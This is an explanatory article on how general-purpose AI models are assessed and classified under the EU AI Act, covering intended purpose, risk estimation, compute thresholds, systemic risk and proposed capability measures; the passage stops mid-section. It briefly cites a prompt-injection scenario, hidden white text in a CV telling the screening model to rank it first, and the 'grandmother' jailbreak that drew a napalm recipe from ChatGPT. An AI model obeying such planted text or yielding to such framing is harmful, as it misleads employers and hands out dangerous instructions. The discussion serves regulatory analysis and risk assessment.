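# Assessing the risks and quality of general-purpose AI models that have no fixed intended use

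## Why assessment usually starts from an intended use

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. Developers release these models without fixing what they are for, which makes it hard to judge whether they are safe and good enough. Product assessment normally begins with a statement of what the product does, for whom, and under what conditions. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, builds on this tradition of product assessment and now also covers general-purpose models.

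European product law can apply different tests to the same product depending on its intended use. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, the permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. A manufacturer has to meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. Intended use can also determine whether a product's quality is acceptable. Most buyers would have had no claim over a pony that stood two centimetres taller than advertised, but a French court cancelled one such sale because the seller had sold the pony for competitions and it was too tall to enter them.

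The AI Act applies this thinking to software. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". No use of a product can therefore count as misuse until somebody has stated its purpose.

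Both definitions concern AI systems rather than models. A system is the finished product that a person uses, made of one or more models plus an interface, tools and settings. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. For a product that uses a language model to rank CVs for recruiters, an assessor can name the users (recruiters), the people it affects (applicants for the advertised jobs) and the consequences of each kind of error. The assessor can name none of these for the language model itself, because other customers may be using it to translate leases or write code. The Act's definition also gives the model no intended purpose.

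### Assessing a product whose use is known

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) classify tools that score or rank job candidates as high-risk under the EU AI Act, even where a recruiter makes the final decision. Providers of these tools will have to run the risk management process in *Article 9* of the Act from 2 December 2027, a date that was postponed from an earlier one.

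The provider of the CV product first writes down its purpose, for example to rank applications in German and English for office jobs at mid-sized firms. Then it lists what could go wrong in that use and in foreseeable misuse. The product might reject qualified women more often than qualified men. An applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to rank it first. An employer might run the tool on existing staff to pick people for dismissal.

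Next comes estimation. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and leaves open how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply the two for each hazard and add up the results:

expected harm = Σ (people exposed × probability of the harm × severity of the harm)

In an invented example, 2,000 qualified and 10,000 unqualified people apply in a year. The product wrongly rejects 6% of the qualified applicants and wrongly shortlists 3% of the unqualified ones. If a lost interview scores 10 for severity and a recruiter's wasted hour scores 1, wrongful rejections contribute 2,000 × 0.06 × 10 = 1,200 and wasted hours contribute 10,000 × 0.03 × 1 = 300. Four-fifths of the harm comes from rejecting qualified applicants, so the provider should work on that first. The severity scores are judgements, and another assessor might defend 5 or 50 for a lost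 interview, but both assessors would be scoring the same harm.

Article 9 sets an order of preference for the measures that follow. The provider first removes or reduces a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then controls what it cannot remove, and then informs and where appropriate trains the organisations that use the product. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Before release it also tests the product against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". These are functional requirements in the sense that a test can show whether the product meets them. Suppose the provider has set a limit of 7% on wrongful rejections and a maximum gap of two percentage points between men and women. Among the 2,000 qualified applicants, the product rejects 48 of the 1,200 men (4%) and 72 of the 800 women (9%). The overall rate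 of 6% is within the limit, but the gap of five points is too large.

Without a purpose, this calculation loses its inputs. For a model with many uses, the average expected harm per use is

R = Σ w(u) × r(u)

where w(u) is the share of the model's use that goes to use u, and r(u) is the expected harm each time somebody puts it to that use. The CV product has one use, so R is simply the figure for screening. Now let the language model cause 0.01 units of expected harm per use when it drafts letters and 1 unit when it screens applicants. If screening makes up 1% of its use, R is about 0.02. If screening makes up 10%, R is about 0.11, more than five times as much, and nobody has touched the model. Before release the model's provider does not know these shares, and cannot write out the full list of uses either.

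### Quality and risk, capability and propensity

The invented screener also shows why an assessor has to distinguish quality from risk. Quality is how well a product does the job its users have for it. The closest term in the AI Act is performance, defined as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The screener is decent by that measure, since it keeps 94% of the qualified applicants, but it still carries a risk of discrimination that its provider had ruled out. The language model alone has no intended purpose, so this definition of performance does not apply to it. The concept of risk still partly applies, because a model that can explain how to make a poison is a hazard whatever its provider has written about its purpose.

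A model's capability also differs from its propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped, and propensity is what it tends to do. A language model may be capable of guessing an applicant's age from a graduation year, but whether it marks older applicants down when it ranks them is a matter of propensity. Testing for one does not establish the other. Boine and Rolnick describe the same gap in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, without using these words. OpenAI trained it partly on human ratings of its answers, which can make racist outputs less likely without making them impossible. Boine and Rolnick also recount how one user got a recipe for napalm out of ChatGPT by claiming to miss a grandmother who used to recite it at bedtime.

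In the CV product, the provider writes the instructions and recruiters only upload applications, so a test on realistic applications, including any with hidden white text, covers most of what matters. But anyone can prompt an openly available model, and some people will deliberately look for the worst it can do.

### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. An annex listed high-risk purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring and the examination of asylum claims, and a system intended for one of them fell under the strict rules. The final Act kept this method, and the 2026 draft guidelines use it to distinguish between hiring tools that could all run on one language model. A tool that ranks candidates for an employer is high-risk, but one that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy is outside the category because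 the candidate controls it. Software that only sorts incoming CVs into a searchable database, or schedules interviews, is exempt because these are narrow procedural tasks.

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) says that purpose was one of the foundations of the draft proposal, and that systems that could serve an indeterminate number of objectives might not fit this approach. The difficulty was not new in 2021, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, in June 2020.

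According to Boine and Rolnick, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, changed its position twice. In November 2021 it proposed a recital under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would trigger no duties. Anyone who put such a system to a high-risk use would legally become its provider. In May 2022 the Council proposed applying most of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, unless the provider had explicitly excluded those uses. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to avoid these duties by writing the exclusion into their terms. The version that the Council settled in November 2022 and adopted in December kept some high-risk duties but suspended them until a later act specified how they should apply.

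The Council's definition also drew criticism. It covered any system whose provider intended it to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition or translation, and Uuk and colleagues thought this might include methods as simple as linear regression. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their products were general-purpose systems under the draft and another 13% were unsure.

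OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days after the Council had settled its text. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January. The European Parliament had not yet fixed its position when ChatGPT was released, and in June 2023 it moved the duties from the system to the model. Providers of "foundation models", trained on broad data and designed for generality of output, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to involve independent experts in testing and document the model so that companies building on it could meet their own obligations.

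The final Act kept the Parliament's approach but changed the terms. It has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, alongside the rules on high-risk systems. Its most serious category for models, systemic risk, depends on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can fall into this category even if no one has specified a use for it.

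### Regulating models or regulating uses

Boine and Rolnick argue against relying on intended purpose largely because the high-risk rules assume that the purpose is known before the system is designed. The rules require the provider to remove risks through design, choose data that suit the people on whom the system will be used, and reach a level of accuracy fit for the purpose. But a general-purpose provider does not know at the design stage whether anybody will use its product for recruitment. Even a willing provider could not comply in advance, because the right data and accuracy differ from one use to the next and, unlike the geotextile maker with its two standards, the provider would have thousands to meet.

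Boine and Rolnick think that handing the duties to downstream organisations would not make the scheme work. These organisations would need access to the training data and technical details of the model, and would usually have to train the model further. Many of them are schools, courts and local authorities. Boine and Rolnick expect that some will ignore the rules and others will avoid such models.

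The argument is convincing for everything that depends on a population. No test before release can show that a language model will rank applicants fairly at every firm that might use it. Some of the supporting examples are weaker. One is a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to generate candidate chemical weapons, but that model had a clear purpose. The example shows the danger of considering only the stated purpose, which the concept of foreseeable misuse is meant to prevent. Product law already covers more than the uses a maker intends. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in the text that Eduverse reproduces as *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, covers items that consumers are likely to use even if they were not intended for consumers. The paper is a conference draft from before the final Act, so its criticism applies to the 2021 proposal and the Parliament's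 version.

The opposing view is that the law should regulate only uses, because risk arises only in use. The Council's text of November 2021 is the clearest legal expression of this view. For example, a language model affects job applicants only once an employer uses a CV-screening product built on it. The product's builder knows which population it will be used on, can insist on human review and can decide not to build it at all. Duties on the model would burden people who use it to write letters as well as recruiters. This argument works for CV screening, but it fails when someone asks a model for a napalm recipe, because the person choosing the use is also the person least likely to assess the risk. Regulating only uses also leaves every downstream company to discover the same defect in the same model separately, without the access needed to repair it.

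Neither side's position fully matches recent EU texts. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a general-purpose system has a very wide intended purpose. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose includes them, and a bare disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. This would close the May 2022 loophole. But it helps an assessor little, because a purpose that covers nearly everything still does not specify a population or the consequences of errors.

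The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, bans AI systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems not intended for this if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Developers may still build the underlying technical capability. An assessor has to establish how the system, including its safeguards, behaves when people misuse it in ways the provider could have foreseen.

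If only uses matter, the assessor of the CV product goes through every step from purpose to test, while the assessor of the language model has nothing to pass or fail, though the model's provider may have to hand over documentation. Boine and Rolnick think the model's assessor has to start before any use is known. They also want providers to publish their "hand patches", the rules they add after release to block particular tricks, because a patch stops one prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. The final Act gives both assessors work to do, especially when the model is among the most capable. Testing whether the product ranks German applicants fairly doesn't show how the model responds to requests for napalm, and a model that refuses every such request may still mark down female applicants.

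## Deciding which EU duties apply to a model

Because the AI Act has a separate chapter for models, the assessor of a language model starts by classifying it, without considering its intended use. The provider's duties depend on whether the model is a general-purpose AI model and, if so, whether it carries systemic risk. The amending regulation of July 2026 did not change these rules. The European Commission's consolidated text keeps the original wording of *Article 51* and of the articles on procedure and documentation that follow it.

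Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding on providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Is it a general-purpose AI model?

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how the provider sells it. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Act does not define generality or specify how many tasks make a wide range.

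The recitals, which explain the articles without creating duties, help a little. Recital 97 only repeats the definition. Recital 98 gives a rough standard by which a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, for example by predicting the next word of a text. Recital 99 describes large generative models as a typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many different tasks.

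The Commission concluded that it could not draw up a precise list of tasks, so it chose a proxy. Its indicative criterion is that the model was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Experts convened by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, advised on the guidelines.

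The draft had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Several of the Commission's reference models had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but they came from academic groups and research non-profits. The Commission raised the threshold because it decided that these models did not represent those the Act is meant to cover.

The range of tasks a model can perform can override the criterion. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it is not a general-purpose model because it performs only one task. A model that only makes music is not general-purpose either, even if it can sing lyrics. Conversely, a model below the threshold is a general-purpose model if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

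These examples are all easy to classify. A model that writes and repairs software in forty programming languages but does little else would be harder. The Commission counts code as text, so the model could meet the criterion, but Article 3(63) doesn't define the words that determine whether forty languages count as forty tasks or one. Settling that would require testing the model itself.

The duties fall on the provider that places the model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a provider can be a company that never offers the model to outsiders but uses it in processes essential to a service it sells.

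### Estimating training compute

For most language models a rule of thumb is enough for a first estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate should count only those.

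Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the Commission's threshold of 10²³. A model with one billion parameters, the size mentioned in recital 98, would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so some models that fit the recital will not meet the Commission's criterion.

Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

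6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A main training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 90 times the threshold for a general-purpose model. It is 10% below 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and so carries systemic risk. But for this higher threshold the provider has to count cumulative compute, including compute used to improve the model after the main training run and some of the compute used to prepare its data.

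Suppose the provider also has the model generate 8 trillion tokens of training data and trains it on the best tenth. Generating the data takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the selected 0.8 trillion tokens adds 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

If the provider had been allowed to leave out the discarded material, the total would have been 9.6 × 10²⁴. The Commission counts it because the provider had to generate everything to find the best tenth. But generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count. On that wording, a provider that published its practice material would, without changing the model, fall back below the threshold at 9.5 × 10²⁴.

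Providers can also leave out the compute they use for safety tests, failed experiments, and training a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. The exemption for parent models leaves a gap, because a small model can acquire much of its parent's ability while its own compute count stays low. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. For the invented model, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 7.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

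### Does it carry systemic risk?

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market. The effect may come from the model's reach (how widely people use it) or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities only by comparison with the most advanced models.

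A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output. They also cover benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the numbers of business customers and registered end users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

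*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. Since companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run begins. The provider of the invented model would not have had to notify under its original plan, but it would have had to within two weeks of settling on the practice material, possibly long before release. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

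The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model can cross the threshold through later training.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model should not be in the category, but it bears the burden of proof. It might submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, to show that the model is much less capable than the leading models. It cannot rely on safeguards, because classification depends on capability rather than propensity. If a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but its provider has trained it to refuse, the Commission will count the refusals as risk mitigation but not as grounds for leaving the model out of the category.

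The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day the provider is informed. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can give new reasons and ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

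### What the provider then has to do

The table shows the main duties. The middle column covers models released under a free and open-source licence, with public parameters, architecture and usage information, if they carry no systemic risk and the provider does not charge for them.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
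| Documentation for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
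| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The duties in the first four rows come from Article 53. Those in the last four rows come from Article 55, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Downstream providers, the companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems, need the documentation to meet their own obligations.

The documentation for the authorities must include at least the items listed in Annex XI, such as the model's architecture, training data, compute and energy use. The annex also requires a list of the tasks the model is intended to perform, although the Act assigns the model no intended purpose. "Answering questions and drafting text" would be a truthful entry, but an assessor could not derive a test from it. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation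 strategy, including the criteria, metrics and results.

These duties do not set a minimum quality for the model. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires the documentation to include the model's evaluation results, but the model does not have to reach a particular score. A provider could record that its model gets 40% of arithmetic questions wrong and still comply.

Article 15 sets stricter requirements for high-risk AI systems, which must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not fix a number either, but a high-risk system's purpose gives people a basis for judging what is appropriate. For example, if a CV-screening product rejects 30% of qualified applicants, its provider would struggle to argue that this is accurate enough for recruitment.

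Competence is a condition for being covered by the model rules. A language model that does nothing competently falls outside Article 3(63), so its provider has none of these duties. The cybersecurity requirement is the closest the rules come to setting a level of quality, and it applies only to models with systemic risk.

### The Code of Practice and the dates

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the Article 53 duties, which apply to all providers. The third chapter, on safety and security, sets out a process for meeting Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk.

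In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that the Code was adequate. The Commission now focuses on checking whether signatories follow it, and may consider their commitments when setting fines. Only harmonised European standards can create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the AI Act. Signing the Code does not create one, but the Code is meant to serve until those standards exist.

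A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show in another way that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, may also ask it more often for information and for access to its models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance with the other duties in its own way. PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* that Meta refused to sign any of it. The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers have signed.

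The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market from that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and need not retrain a model if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

### Does compute pick out the right models?

The reasons for starting with compute are largely practical. A provider can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, and without having to agree on a definition of generality. Compute is also somewhat related to the risks the Act addresses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points to scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage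 if misused and is likely to have more users.

Most developers have so far stayed below the higher threshold. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission estimates that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions and says that only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk.

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold will catch too many models if it stays where it is. The Commission says explicitly that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level, but the threshold stays the same until somebody changes it. If the leading models of some future year each took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a new model just above the threshold would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities with about a fiftieth of their compute. Its provider could probably rebut the presumption, but would have to make the case and comply with the duties in the meantime.

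The legislators anticipated this in Recital 111, which (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and supplementing it with benchmarks of capability. The Act lets the Commission do both, and requires it to act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original threshold.

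Better algorithms also cause the opposite error, because developers can get the same ability from less compute. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may one day match the leading models without crossing the threshold that would alert its provider. Article 51 covers such a model by its capabilities, and the Commission can designate it, but somebody first has to notice what it can do. Compute seems to me a defensible way to decide which models to examine first, but it is much weaker as evidence that the rest are safe.

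### A biology model that may escape

Compute and language both matter in the case of ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, but that the Act, as the Commission reads it, doesn't require this.

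The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. These judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and the paper reports no experiment. It also cites researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

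The legal argument is stronger. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the example inputs and outputs the Commission should consider when designating a model, so the legislators evidently had biology in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, and under its guidelines ESM3 probably isn't one, because it produces proteins rather than human language. Recital 98 suggests that it is, since even the smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters.

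Qureshi and colleagues say that this smallest version, which anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens. The rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹, so the developer would have had to train the model on all those tokens about 165 times to reach the higher figure. That figure more plausibly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable model fails the Commission's criterion on compute as well as on language, and would still fail it if only the language rule changed.

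The paper mainly recommends that the Commission read "generality" broadly enough to designate ESM3 now, and that it also revise its guidelines. It also considers amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would take longer but fits the problem better. If a wide range of protein tasks is enough for generality, a weather model that forecasts storms, floods and heatwaves could arguably qualify too, yet the Commission's guidelines exclude models built only for weather.

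### Systemic risk as a legal category

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects to the AI Act's category of systemic risk. In finance, the term means that one institution's failure can bring down others, as in the 2008 crisis. The Act extends it to a model's possible effects on democracy, health and society at large, most of which nobody has yet observed. Carey argues that this turns uncertainty about these models into a legal category without resolving it. A model either carries systemic risk or does not, and the provider largely decides what the risk consists of.

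The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, so a model could leave the systemic-risk category because its competitors had improved, even though it could still do everything that had put it there. The Commission allows for this by noting that society may adapt to more advanced models. Such adaptation is plausible for a model that finds software flaws, once developers have repaired them, but less so for one that helps design a pathogen.

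Carey's complaint about the missing gradations is fair for the classification but overstated for the duties that follow. The Commission expects measures under Article 55 to be proportionate to the risks, so two providers in the same category may have very different amounts of work to do. Providers of general-purpose models identify their own risks, as the provider of the CV-screening product does under Article 9. But a regulator can check the CV-screening provider's list against the product's stated use, which a general-purpose model lacks.

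## Measuring generality, capability and reach directly

Training compute is a proxy for how many kinds of task a model can do and how well it does them. Once a model exists, an assessor can try to measure both directly. The Joint Research Centre (2025) ran a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to work out how, and published their six studies in October. Four of these propose ways to measure a model's generality, capability, reach and harmful tendencies.

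The proposals are the experts' own, and each study carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the European Commission's position. None of the four methods is part of the AI Act or of the guidelines of July 2025, although the same experts advised on these, and the amending regulation of July 2026 did not adopt any of them either. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission leaves open whether it will later use benchmarks to decide if a model is general-purpose. Some companies wanted the option of using capabilities instead of compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for this option but conceded that benchmarks cannot give legal certainty by themselves because they change too fast and lack standard methods.

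### Generality as four abilities

To judge whether a model's range is wide enough, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, test a few underlying abilities instead of a long list of tasks. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that sorts mental abilities into a hierarchy, and from an earlier study that expanded it into 14 abilities relevant to AI. They keep four:

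- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression, or extracting meaning from language and putting ideas into it
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues consider these the minimum for a general-purpose model, and want to save developers from testing all 14. They leave out physical movement, for example, because many demanding tasks do not need it. They accept that a different selection could also be justified. Planning is the most debatable omission, since companies now sell language models as agents that carry out long jobs. A model that reads and reasons well but loses track partway through a ten-step job could get the same score as one that finishes it.

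The study measures the abilities with a procedure called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which rates how much of each ability every test question demands. A puzzle, for example, might need very little searching but a lot of arithmetic. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked them. The existing collection has more than 16,000 questions from published benchmarks.

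The assessor gives the model these questions and works out its success rate at each level of demand for one ability. At each level, the assessor leaves out questions that demand a higher level of any other ability, because the model might get them wrong for lack of that other ability. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model answers 80% of the level-3 reasoning questions correctly, 60% of those at level 4 and 40% of those at level 5. Its success rate passes 50% midway between levels 4 and 5, so its reasoning ability is 4.5.

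An average benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are, and ADeLe largely avoids this problem. Its ratings also help to predict how a model will do on new questions. The study reports an AUROC of 0.85 or higher, so given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the method gives the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time. Such predictions are valuable for a model without a fixed use, because nobody can test it on everything. But ability in this sense is a modest standard, since a model with a reasoning ability of 4.5 still fails half the questions at that level, and few buyers would call that competent.

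The scale also needs correcting. According to the study, doubling the demand halves the log odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). If this held exactly, no model's success rate would ever drop to 50%, because the log odds there are zero and halving a positive number never produces zero.

### What the levels mean in human terms

Readers cannot tell whether a model at level 4.5 is competent without knowing how that level relates to what people can do. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scale so that about one person in 10ˡ can solve a question at level l, which means one in ten at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3. The study illustrates the principle with six tasks, including addition and anagrams. It sorts the questions into four bands by the share of people who got them right, which makes a model's results on different tasks comparable.

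Calibration is affordable at the lower levels. Burden and colleagues suggest using an online panel such as Prolific for hundreds of questions per ability, with dozens of people answering each one. At level 5, an assessor would need around 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting people who are likely to succeed. Extrapolation assumes that the pattern among easy questions continues among hard ones, and they acknowledge that selective recruitment biases the sample. A question's level also depends on the population chosen. A question about quantum mechanics would be level 1 for physicists and perhaps level 4 for the public.

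The study's results for current models use the original ADeLe scale, without this calibration. The study describes 3.0 on that scale as intermediate and 4.5 as well above average. On the proposed human scale, 3.0 would correspond to one person in 1,000 and 4.5 to about one in 30,000, so a regulator could not apply a threshold from one scale to the other.

### From four abilities to one verdict

The assessor then has to combine the scores for the four abilities. For example, a hypothetical model might score 5 on three of them and 2 on quantitative and logical reasoning, with a pass mark of 4.

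| Rule | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 4.25 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 3.98 | No |
| Harmonic mean (4 divided by the sum of 1/score) | 3.64 | No |
| At least three abilities reach 4 | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| All four abilities reach 4 | 3 of 4 | No |

A weak area lowers the harmonic mean most, while the arithmetic mean allows strengths to make up for it. The wording of the Act fits the lenient rules better, because a model that cannot calculate may still translate, summarise and write letters, which is a wide range of tasks. Burden and colleagues also lean towards lenient rules, calling the arithmetic mean a reasonable choice and suggesting three out of four as one possible pass rule.

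They tried the means on 15 models from three families. A selection of the results:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

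The type of mean hardly affects which of these models pass, because their abilities are fairly even, but the pass mark has a large effect. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5, whichever mean the assessor uses. Whether several of the models pass also depends on how many abilities must reach the mark.

The study says that a threshold of 4.0 fits what users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and gives GPT-4o as an example, but its table scores GPT-4o at 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B would also fail. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was near 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule of thumb. At that level, the Act would presume that the model carries systemic risk, yet this test would exclude it from the chapter on general-purpose models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran early versions of ChatGPT, would fail even at a threshold of 2.5, although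 people used it for tasks as varied as writing poems and writing code. A threshold of 4.0 mostly selects models that were strong in 2024, even if weaker models had the same breadth.

Direct measurement does better than compute for the two DeepSeek models in the table. They have 32 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on the outputs of a far larger model, and both score above the 405-billion-parameter Llama. A compute count would miss this because of the exemption for parent models.

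Burden and colleagues also plotted ability against parameter count. Larger models do better, but the gains slow beyond a certain size. Ordinary benchmark scores flatten as they approach 100%, whereas ADeLe levels continue to show differences between strong models. The chart of ability against compute is less trustworthy because its axis is labelled only from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, far less than the compute needed to train Llama 3.1 405B.

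The method would probably miss ESM3, the protein-design model. Its first steps exclude models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks, and none of the four abilities has much to do with proteins. An assessor worried about biological risks would need another method, as they would under the Commission's criterion.

### One score for high-impact capability

High-impact capabilities are relative to the leading models, so an assessor needs a way to rank models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one score using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many measurements in a few numbers.

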